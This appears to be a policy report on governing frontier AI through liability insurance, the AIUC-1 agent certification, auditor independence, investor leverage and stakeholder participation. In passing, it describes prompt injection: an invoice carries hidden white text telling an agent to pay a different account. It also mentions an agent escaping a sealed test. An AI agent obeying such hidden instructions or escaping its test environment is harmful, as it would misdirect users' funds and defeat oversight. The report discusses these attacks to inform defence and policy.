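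The weakest premise is that an insurer could tell which precautions make a frontier model safer. Trout admits that pricing the differences between developers would be very hard, but replies that insurers can require good practices as a condition of cover or base premiums on crude measures such as the size of a company's operations. But to set conditions, an insurer also has to know which practices work, and researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model will behave safely, whereas an inspector knows what a sound storage tank looks like. Charging by size is more convincing, since it would at least discourage companies from expanding a risky activity too fast.

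A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members, which would help with the lack of knowledge but create a risk of capture, because the companies it inspects would own it. Trout's main precedent is the mutual insurer for American nuclear plants, which works alongside the operators' own inspection body and a federal regulator that can revoke licences. No American regulator has that power over AI developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the article.

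### The case for optimism and what insurers already sell

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They said existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and they expected a separate market to develop, as one had for cyber risk. Trout and colleagues think companies could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers work together. Their group of 37, led by AIUC, includes staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They accept that AI changes too fast for insurers to rely on past claims, so they propose testing each system before insuring it and using the scores to set the price, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks.

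Those forecasts are mainly about whether companies will be able to buy insurance, and cyber insurance shows that being able to buy it doesn't necessarily make companies safer. Cyber cover grew into a market worth billions over about twenty years. Yet Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied its record for lessons about AI, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed more attacks. The market for companies that deploy AI will probably resemble cyber, with many buyers and competing insurers, so a convener can expect insurers there to do more to provide cover than to make companies reduce their risks.

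Several specialist products are already on sale. Unless the table says otherwise, the details are from CSIS.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Needs a task whose results the parties can measure |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
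| AIUC | AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer; the customer must certify against AIUC-1 |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies that deploy it |
| AXA XL (since October 2024) | Corrupted training data, use of material without rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for a company's own AI projects, not for users of services such as ChatGPT |
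| PICC, China (a pilot, according to Jia and colleagues) | Copyright, portrait and reputation claims over generated content | Only claims first made during the policy period |

Even $50 million is about 3% of Anthropic's copyright settlement. These products suit a company that deploys AI for a defined purpose better than they suit a frontier model developer.

Deployers also need cover more, because their contracts leave them with most of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. A hospital that paid $60,000 in that period and then faced a $1 million claim from a patient could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. The leading developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but generally not claims for injury, discrimination or defamation. A convener who wants insurers in a framework should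 therefore start with deployers in one industry that use AI for similar tasks, so that an insurer can learn what goes wrong.

### What would draw insurers in

The easiest step is to require insurers to state whether their policies cover AI losses. From 2019, Lloyd's directed its members to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, beginning with property policies. Trout and colleagues want the same for AI, and CSIS suggests that state commissioners agree on a common limit to how broad exclusions may be. Some companies would lose cover they thought they had, as happened with cyber, but they would find out before an accident and could press insurers for a replacement. Brokers such as Marsh have a commercial interest in clear wording, so they are natural allies.

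**Shared incident data.** Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for America's aviation regulator, through which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses. Staff remove identifying details, and people who report get limited protection from punishment. The system receives tens of thousands of reports each year. CSIS and Trout and colleagues propose a similar database for AI at NIST, with reporting voluntary except for severe incidents. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

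Running the database would cost little compared with the other proposals, and even sceptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff want standardised incident data. Companies and insurers are more likely to resist the details. Companies will fear that their reports could help people suing them. CSIS proposes keeping the reports out of court, but that could deprive injured people of evidence. Large insurers may be reluctant to share claims data that gives them an advantage over smaller rivals. CSIS also argues that AI incidents, unlike software flaws, don't show attackers what to exploit. That is true when a chatbot invents a medical code, but an agent that finds a way out of a sealed test does reveal a weakness attackers could use.

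Voluntary incident reports can reveal new kinds of failure but not how often they happen, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many times the systems ran without trouble. An insurer also can't tell from anonymous reports whether the company applying for a policy is careful, so it needs an audit or test of that company's system.

**A government backstop.** Private insurers have often declined to cover extreme losses until a government agreed to pay the largest ones. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up a pool for terrorism losses in 1993. For AI, Trout and colleagues sketch a first layer of about $500 million from private insurers, then an industry-financed fund of tens of billions, with the government covering losses beyond that.

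In the example of a thousand policies with a shared cause, suppose the government promised to pay all losses above $100 million. The insurer would need only $100 million on hand, and the premium would fall from $60,000 to about $6,000. But taxpayers would bear an expected cost of $9 million a year. The control that cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.6% would save the insurer only $400 a policy instead of $4,000, so the insurer would have much less reason to ask for it. Trout and colleagues warn that the American terrorism scheme works in practice as a subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. The government can reduce the problem by charging insurers for its promise, and charging them less when their customers are safer.

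A backstop also needs an exact trigger. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drugmaker Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. A nuclear accident happens at one of roughly a hundred known reactors, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies that have no regulator in common. Opponents of subsidies can reasonably object to protecting some of the world's richest companies, and if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the market will manage without help. CSIS would prepare a backstop now but wait to introduce it until loss data shows how large it should be.

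Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout expects annual premiums of 6–10% of the amount insured, so a $300 million policy would cost a developer $18 million to $30 million a year. The largest developers could easily afford that, but a small one might not, which is a reason to vary the requirement with a company's size. Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover above about $500 million, so a law requiring $2 billion of cover could halt development unless someone created a new insurer.

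The coverage could come from a mutual founded by the developers or a pool that regulators force insurers to join. Insurers would have good reason to oppose the pool, since it would make them cover a risk they have been trying to exclude. The biggest developers would probably object to losing captives, which Microsoft, Meta and Google already use for some other risks. An administration that has promised not to limit AI's development is unlikely to propose such a law, and CSIS does not recommend one. The CSIS study was sponsored by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verifiers.

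Developers could voluntarily form a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers. Six companies are too few to spread a catastrophic loss as ordinary insurance does, and each would have to help pay for the others' accidents. That liability would give each a strong reason to demand the right to inspect the others, a right the White House accord does not provide. The most careful developers might refuse to share losses with the least careful, so the founders would need to agree on minimum standards before anyone paid in.

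## Using customers, auditors and investors as leverage

AI companies cannot last long without customers, though they have operated with very little insurance. Even without a new law, a bank or hospital can refuse to buy an AI product until the supplier produces evidence that its controls work. CSIS notes that business customers already turn away suppliers who cannot prove that they have the right insurance.

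### How customers spread a standard

SOC 2, the usual audit of a software supplier's controls, spread because customers asked for it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. Licensed independent accountants use them to assess a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). An audit always covers security, and the supplier can add subjects such as privacy. A "Type 1" report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A "Type 2" report, which careful customers prefer, also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over several months.

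No general law requires a software company to have a SOC 2 report, but having one saves work for both the company and its customers. If 100 customers each inspected the same 50 suppliers, they would need 5,000 inspections. Agreeing to accept one kind of report would reduce that to 50 audits.

A few customers can start the spread of audits. Suppose an audit costs a supplier $100,000 a year and each dollar of sales brings 40 cents of profit. The audit pays for itself if it saves $250,000 in sales, or 2.5% of revenue for a company with $10 million in annual sales. One large customer may be worth that much. The supplier will then show the report to everyone, including small customers who could never have insisted on an audit, and its rivals will need one to compete. The supplier's own suppliers also come under pressure to be audited, because auditors check how a company manages them. Ostendio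 (2022), a compliance software company, reported that demand for SOC 2 audits had risen by almost 50% by 2022.

Popularity can also make the audits worse. Many customers only check that a report exists, so suppliers have little reason to pay for a strict auditor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser writes that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged SOC 2's credibility. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from a compliance firm, compares the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that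 the AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027. Better criteria will help only if customers also start to care who did the audit.

### AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents

AIUC, the start-up behind the standard, launched in July 2025, planning to do for AI agents what SOC 2 had done for software. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as answering customers or paying invoices, with little human supervision.

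According to Insurance Journal, Rune Kvist, a founder and the chief executive, was Anthropic's first product hire and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. His co-founders are Brandon Wang, who had founded a consumer underwriting business, and Rajiv Dattani, who had been a partner at McKinsey and chief operating officer of METR, which evaluates frontier models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led a $15 million funding round that also included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's blog post that cites a podcast with Kvist, puts the money raised at $40 million by September 2026.

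In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), Kvist said that regulation was "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already retreating from voluntary safety commitments. He thought insurance could give companies a financial reason to reduce risk, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. His prediction of a $500 billion market for insuring agents by 2030 is best read as a sales pitch, given that businesses spent roughly $16 billion on cyber insurance worldwide in 2025.

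AIUC wrote the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. It also recruited a consortium of corporate security chiefs, who decide whether a supplier's product is safe enough to buy. This was shrewd because the chiefs could tell AIUC what evidence they wanted and might later ask suppliers for it.

The consortium has grown quickly, but the published figures are AIUC's own and don't all count the same group. In February 2026, Schellman (2026), the audit firm that Desai runs, reported "60+" security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. In August, KPMG (2026) reported more than 250 from Fortune 1000 companies, so part of the growth may come from the wider definition. Deutscher's report on the White House accord used the later number but described the group as Fortune 500. The figures also count individual security leaders, who can advise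 on a standard without committing their companies to buy only certified products.

Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in the standard, under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. A supplier gets a certificate as follows:

1. It chooses the agent it wants to certify, and an auditor that AIUC has accredited.
2. AIUC attacks the agent in simulated situations to see whether it will leak data, invent facts or take actions it should not.
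3. The auditor collects evidence about the supplier's policies and controls and writes a report.
4. AIUC issues the certificate.
5. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor repeats its review every year.
6. The supplier can buy insurance, with a price and terms that depend on the results.

One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An invoice might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the payment to a different bank account. AIUC revises its standard each quarter to reflect new research and incidents, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against it.

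The reported number of tests varies, and the tests themselves may well differ between agents. KPMG reports more than 900 on aIQ Capture, an agent it built itself. TechIntelPro's *UiPath becomes founding contributor to AIUC-1 security standard* reports more than 1,000 scenarios, and the audit firm LRQA reports thousands every quarter. The failure rate is more useful to a customer than the number of tests. If an agent passes 900 independent tests without failing, the customer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.33%. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a month could still fail more than 300 times. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers will look for situations that the testers left out.

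ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was among the first companies to get an AIUC-1 certificate and announced an insurance policy along with it. According to KPMG, Fin (Intercom's customer-service agent), the legal AI company Harvey and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable are also certified. The financial software company BlackLine followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). None of these companies signed the White House accord. AIUC-1 certifies an agent in a particular product, not the model underneath it.

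Other organisations have made the AIUC-1 certificate easier to find and to get. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting certified companies display it in a public registry that customers use to compare suppliers. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that on October 19 the two organisations announced a joint offering, which they called the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI agents. Desai explains that it pairs a SOC 2 audit with AIUC-1 certification, so a supplier already paying for the audit can add the certification. This could do more for AIUC-1 than recruiting new consortium members, because SOC 2 auditors already have suppliers as clients.

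There is less evidence that buyers are insisting on AIUC-1. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reports that start-up founders had mixed reactions when AIUC launched. Zeltser tells companies that demand from buyers would be the clearest reason to get certified, but recommends certification even without that demand, as a way to build trust. So far, the named adopters are mostly suppliers that want to reassure customers, along with auditors that want to sell audits. To measure demand, a convener could ask the 250 security leaders how many have written AIUC-1 into a purchase contract.

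### One company with several jobs

AIUC does work that other standards divide among separate bodies.

| Job | SOC 2 | ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | AICPA | International Organization for Standardization | AIUC, with advisers |
| Approves the auditors | State licensing boards, with peer review | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Does the checking | Accounting firm | Certification body | AIUC tests the agent; the auditor reviews the controls |
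| Gives the verdict | Accounting firm | Certification body | AIUC |
| Sells related insurance | Nobody in the scheme | Nobody in the scheme | AIUC |

Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more agents pass, and an auditor that displeases AIUC could lose its accreditation. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid agencies to rate their securities and often got inflated ratings.

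The supplier also decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data, because the standard does not define "AI agent". A company could certify a harmless assistant and let customers assume that the certificate covers its riskier products. Suppliers can also meet some of the requirements on safety and society with documents alone.

Some of the organizations that helped AIUC also have conflicts of interest. UiPath, an automation company, helped write the standard and arranged to have its own product audited against it. KPMG joined the consortium when it announced its certificate, and Dattani said "a broader assurance relationship" would follow. The Cloud Security Alliance contributed to the standard before adding it to the registry. Companies with practical experience are useful in drafting a standard, but customers shouldn't treat their endorsements of it as independent.

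AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. A rating agency in 2007 had much less to lose from a bad rating. Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of the insurance industry in the 1890s, is a partial precedent. It wrote safety standards for electrical goods and tested products against them for more than a century, and shops and inspectors came to trust its mark. However, it did not sell insurance, and it was a non-profit for most of that time.

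The strength of the founders' defence depends on who pays the claims. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* quotes Kvist as saying that "leading insurers" were offering cover to companies that earned the certificate, so AIUC may bear only part of the losses.

Suppose AIUC would earn $100,000 from certifying a doubtful agent and arranging its insurance, and that the agent's flaws add $300,000 to expected claims. AIUC would lose $200,000 by certifying the agent if it paid all of those added claims, but would gain $70,000 if it paid a tenth of them. It would have a financial reason to refuse only if it paid more than a third. An insurer that kept losing money would eventually stop working with AIUC, but that might take years, and a young company may care more about growing now. AIUC could make its defence much stronger by publishing how much of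 each loss it bears, or by taking a fee that falls when claims rise.

Even an insurer that paid every claim would care only about harm its policies cover. AIUC could answer the other criticisms by letting an outside body accredit the auditors and by publishing failure rates. The AICPA's involvement already helps a little, because accountants who do SOC 2 audits hold licences that AIUC cannot take away. Until AIUC does more, Zeltser sensibly advises customers to treat the certificate as useful evidence of testing, find out which agent and model version it covers, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

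### Who counts as an external auditor?

Under the White House accord, the six companies promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator by December 31. As Desai points out, the text does not define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company would keep its promise whether it hired the consultants who designed its controls or gave a research group full access for six months.

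These are the main choices still to settle, with a reasonable minimum for each:

| Choice | What to decide | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Which skills the audit team needs | People who can test frontier models, and people who can check records and internal controls |
| Independence | Which business ties rule an auditor out | No stake in the company, no part in designing its controls and no large contracts for other work |
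| Scope | Which models and controls the audit covers | Every model above an agreed level of capability, including those that only the company's own staff use |
| Access | What the auditor may see | Logs, staff, incident records and versions of the model without its safeguards |
| Publication | Who reads the result | The full report for the board and a regulator; a public summary of scope, limits and main findings |
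| Payment | Who pays the auditor and can dismiss it | A fixed term, and fees that do not depend on the verdict |

Competence and independence can conflict, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the developers or used to. AIUC's chief executive came from Anthropic and one of its investors helped to found Anthropic, which would be awkward if AIUC ever certified Anthropic's products. Large accounting firms have long experience of independence rules but much less of testing models. Deloitte, EY and PwC are all building AI audit services, which Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* describes as a significant source of new revenue. These firms also sell consulting, so they would need to choose which AI companies to advise and which to audit. Desai thinks a credible audit needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals,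 and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

An audit hardly helps if the auditor can't examine the company's systems. Developers rarely let outsiders check their systems, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, and OpenAI's sharing of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack was an exception. An auditor should agree on access in writing before starting, and its report should list anything the company refused to show. Some details should not be published, since a detailed account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a company can hide a bad result if the public learns only that an audit took place.

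Good experimental evidence on auditor payment comes from a different industry. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the rules for about half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers introduced these changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Repeating a measurement is also harder with a frontier model than with smoke, because experts don't agree on how to measure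 models.

The six companies could copy the fund and the assignment without waiting for a law. They already meet to update their standards, and each could pay a share of the cost into a fund that an outside body controls. Smaller developers might pay less, which would address Desai's worry that expensive audits could shut them out. Customers could also act without the White House. If twenty large buyers published the minimum they would accept from an AI auditor, developers would have a reason to meet it even if the accord's text never changed.

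### Licensing independent verifiers

CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against agreed standards. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a similar system. A government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private bodies that show they can check for them. A developer would choose and pay one of these bodies. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any verifier that did poor work.

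A law could offer developers an incentive to take part. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would originally have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. CSIS considers the main benefit to be information that would let insurers tell careful customers from careless ones.

Licensing private verifiers would ease the shortage of government experts. Verifiers can match the developers' salaries, and a regulator needs fewer specialists to supervise a few verifiers than to inspect every model itself. It still needs some, because officials have to understand the tests to judge whether a verifier is doing them well.

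Developers could shop for a lenient verifier, which is a serious danger even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers each have an 80% chance of rejecting an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that privately tries all five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one approval, compared with 20% if it tries only one. Competition makes the problem worse over time, because strict verifiers lose customers to lenient ones.

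Europe has had this problem with medical devices, where governments designate private bodies to approve devices and manufacturers choose which body to use. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the faults of a model that had poisoned patients, and found a Czech body willing to approve it. The EU later tightened its supervision of these bodies.

To reduce shopping for lenient verifiers, a licensing law could require developers to register each audit before it begins, so that a rejection stays on record if they go elsewhere. The regulator could also assign the verifier, as in Gujarat, or retest a sample of approved models and publish each verifier's errors. Any legal protection should lapse if the developer hid evidence, and injured people should be able to sue a careless verifier. A law with none of these safeguards could be worse than no licences,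 because a lenient certificate would then protect the developer in court. But opponents of licensing should compare it with the present arrangement, in which the accord's signers can pick any auditor they like and nobody can disqualify one.

### What investors can ask for

Investors have the most influence just before they invest. A fund considering a large private investment in a developer can ask to see audit reports, demand prompt notice of serious incidents and make its investment conditional on a board committee with the power to delay a release. A venture fund may have mixed motives, since it profits if the company it backs beats its rivals. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy has more reason to worry about an accident that would hurt its other holdings.

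Investors have less influence after a company lists on the stock market. Shareholders can propose resolutions, but the votes generally do not bind the board. In 2024, a resolution asking Apple to report on its use of AI won more than a third of the votes. Shareholders can also sell, but someone else then owns the shares and the company loses no cash. A company faces legal risk if safety claims in its prospectus mislead investors, so asking for specific disclosures can be useful even for a fund with few votes.

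Anthropic's public shareholders will have very little leverage. According to Fortune's article on the company's share structure, its filing of October 26, 2026 gives the power to elect most of the board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company, so the other shareholders could not outvote them even together. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without giving up the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

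A good argument for this arrangement is that it protects Anthropic from shareholders who would sacrifice safety for quicker profits, but it also protects the company from those who think it is taking too much risk. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment can change it. The founders of Meta and Google also control their companies, through shares with extra votes. A convener who wants investors to press any of these companies should therefore concentrate on lenders and large funds about to buy new shares, because they can still refuse to provide money.

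## Including civil society, workers and affected people

When a landlord uses an AI model to screen tenants, a rejected applicant cannot put pressure on the model's developer by withholding investment or refusing to buy its products. Many applicants never learn that a model was involved. A convener who ranks parties by power will leave these people out, and may well still get every signature the framework needs.

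### What a framework gains from people with little power

People who live with a system know things about it that its designers don't. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, describes an example from Denver in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969). In her account, officials planning help for a poor neighbourhood assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a wage cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to create credit institutions. Similarly, a warehouse worker may know that colleagues skip a safety check to keep up with an AI scheduling system, something the developer would never see in its logs.

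This argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Nobody has first-hand experience of a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI, so a convener working on that risk will learn more from biologists than from a public meeting. But the public would bear most of the harm, so it has a strong claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

Including these groups can also make a framework more legitimate. Critics can easily dismiss a text that only companies wrote, but a union or patients' group can vouch for one it helped to write. Conveners can abuse that support. Arnstein warned that participation without power lets those in charge claim they considered all sides, while only some benefit.

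Finally, a framework needs people who will defend it. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, the companies it covered had little reason to fight for reporting duties that cost them money. A union whose members rely on a clause is more likely to notice when a company drops it, and can mobilise them.

### Why conveners leave them out

Conveners often say they have no time to consult civil society. The White House accord that Zuckerberg and his colleagues produced in less than ten days is one page long, and a consumer group could have read it in an afternoon. Useful comments on a long technical code, however, take weeks.

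When people lack technical expertise, it is better to offer them help than to exclude them. Someone who wrongly lost benefits because of an algorithm can describe what happened without understanding how the algorithm works, and a group that has to judge technical clauses can hire an adviser.

Some information, such as an unrepaired software flaw or a way around a model's safeguards, should stay among a few people. But a draft promise to hire an auditor contains no such secret, and the convener can move sensitive details into an annex that fewer people see.

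*Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI labs, found that some staff worried their efforts would amount to "participation washing", which means claiming to include people without giving them any power. The worry is reasonable, but a company can deal with it by stating honestly how much influence it is offering.

Conveners seldom admit publicly that they may not like what outsiders say. An AI practitioner quoted in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) said that consulting people can be a problem because "we're going to get answers we don't want".

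### Informing, consulting, sharing decisions and holding a veto

Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people while pretending to involve them. Above them come informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism, and then partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She admitted that real life might have 150 rungs. Four degrees are enough for judging most AI frameworks:

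| Degree | What outsiders can do | Place on Arnstein's ladder | What the rules look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Learn what the organisers decided | Rung 3 | Organisers publish the text when it is finished and provide no way to reply |
| Consulting | Give opinions that the organisers may ignore | Rung 4, or rung 5 with seats on an advisory board | A survey, hearing or comment period, after which the organisers decide alone |
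| Sharing decisions | Negotiate or vote on the text | Rungs 6 and 7 | Voting seats, and rules that one side cannot change by itself |
| Holding a veto | Stop a particular decision | No rung of its own; some arrangements on rungs 6 and 7 include one | A named decision needs the outsiders' consent |

A body's name is a poor guide to its power. Arnstein, for example, found "citizens' policy boards" that made no policy. It is more useful to check who chooses the outsiders, when they first see a draft, who can change the rules, and what happens if the outsiders say no.

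Who chooses the options people are asked about also matters. Surveys in poor American neighbourhoods found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the mothers didn't know what else they could ask for, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. A convener who asks patients only how a chatbot should word its warnings won't learn whether they would rather speak to a nurse.

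How much influence seats give a group depends on the voting rule. Residents in Philadelphia won five of the eleven seats on a planning committee in the late 1960s. Under simple majority voting, the other six members could have outvoted them every time. If a decision had needed eight votes, any four members could have blocked it. The residents had more reliable protection from a rule that no plan could go to the city council until officials had settled any disagreement with them.

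A veto is most useful to those who are content with the status quo. If no AI rule exists yet, a company that blocks a draft can carry on as before, while a tenants' group gains nothing by blocking it. Requiring unanimous agreement therefore favours the companies, though it sounds fair. A group with little power is better off seeking majority voting on new duties and a veto over any later attempt to weaken them.

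### What AI developers do in practice

Kallina and colleagues compared official advice on involving stakeholders with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups. Twenty-six recommended involvement as a way to rebalance power over decisions, and 22 as a way to anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them.

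| Group | Respondents who said the system affected it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

About 36 of the 130 respondents (28%) worked on systems that affected the public, and about five (4%) consulted the public. Even if all five were among those 36, only about one in seven of that group did so. More respondents (58%) involved typical users. The most common reason for involving anyone was to understand stakeholders' needs, and only 11% wanted to give affected people some control. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide a system's purpose. One interviewee had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

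The study is good evidence that companies mostly involve people who affect their revenue, but weaker evidence of how common each practice is across the industry, because the sample was not random. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and most respondents were men in Britain. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, so ordinary practice may be worse than the study suggests. The study also doesn't show how the few frontier developers behave.

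For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) classified 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

- In all 80 projects, participants helped to shape the user interface.
- In 8, they could influence the model itself, for example which information it used.
- In 8, the aim was for them to help shape the system's scope and purpose.
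- In 74, the project's leaders chose who took part.
- In 3, community members took part from beginning to end.

Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Interviewees blamed a lack of time and money, and one said that by "participatory" they meant two hours.

No project let participants reject AI altogether. This partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers, since a project that dropped AI after residents objected would probably not have led to a paper about designing an AI system. The count also depends on what each team chose to report. It cannot show whether deeper participation produced better or safer systems, which is the evidence a sceptical convener would most want.

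An opinion post on the OECD's AI website, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 projects that is almost certainly this one. It also reports, from fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, that even when a community has a real say in a system's design, control often returns to the builders once the system is running. Outside groups can lose influence over shared frameworks in the same way. The White House accord's signers have agreed to keep updating their standards, so a group they consulted only once would have no say in the next version.

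### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, which technology companies announced in 2016, promised civil society seats on its board, not just consultation. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies and non-profit organisations must have equal numbers of seats. By 2020 the partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit or civic groups.

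Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the partnership, and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance. The partnership, whose members included Amazon and Microsoft, both sellers of facial recognition, had published educational material on the technology but taken no position on whether anyone should use it.

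Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied that its programmes were only two years old and that changing an industry takes time. She mentioned a deepfake detection contest that Facebook and Microsoft had joined. She also said work on fairness had influenced companies but would not name them, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Discretion may have made companies more willing to talk. But a campaigning group has to justify its time to its supporters, and it can't do that by citing successes it isn't allowed to describe.

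The equal board seats did not solve Access Now's problem, because the board governs the partnership and has no control over what Amazon or Microsoft sells. The partnership lists adopting its recommendations as one way members can take part, but describes no penalty for ignoring them. Civil society groups therefore helped make decisions about the partnership, but the companies only had to listen to them about facial recognition.

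The partnership has kept growing since then, and Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* gives a total of 142 partners. The list in Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still includes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the rights group Article 19. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members in 2020, are no longer on it, and it is unclear why they left. Some companies have also left, including Samsung and McKinsey, which were on an earlier list. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, Google, Meta and OpenAI are on the 2025 list, and Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI are not. Companies provided 53% of the partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy provided the rest.

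Partnership on AI's influence is harder to judge. Its clearest achievement is a framework for labelling and handling AI-generated media, and 18 organisations wrote up how they had applied it. *Regulating Reality* (2025) reports that participants in the partnership's work on such media included the BBC, Google, OpenAI, TikTok and the human rights group WITNESS. A NIST report cited the partnership's research on how developers document their models. In July 2026 the partnership announced a public hub and a report to track progress on responsible AI (Partnership on AI, 2026). These examples show that companies take part and officials read the results, but they don't show whether companies behave differently afterwards, which was the subject of Access Now's complaint.

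### Forty initiatives in other industries

Since the 1990s, other industries have tried to govern themselves jointly with civil society through multi-stakeholder initiatives. MSI Integrity, a non-profit research group, studied these initiatives for ten years. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 that set international standards affecting human rights, with more than 10,000 participating companies. Sixteen of the 40 deal with farming, forestry or fishing, one deals with technology and none deal with AI.

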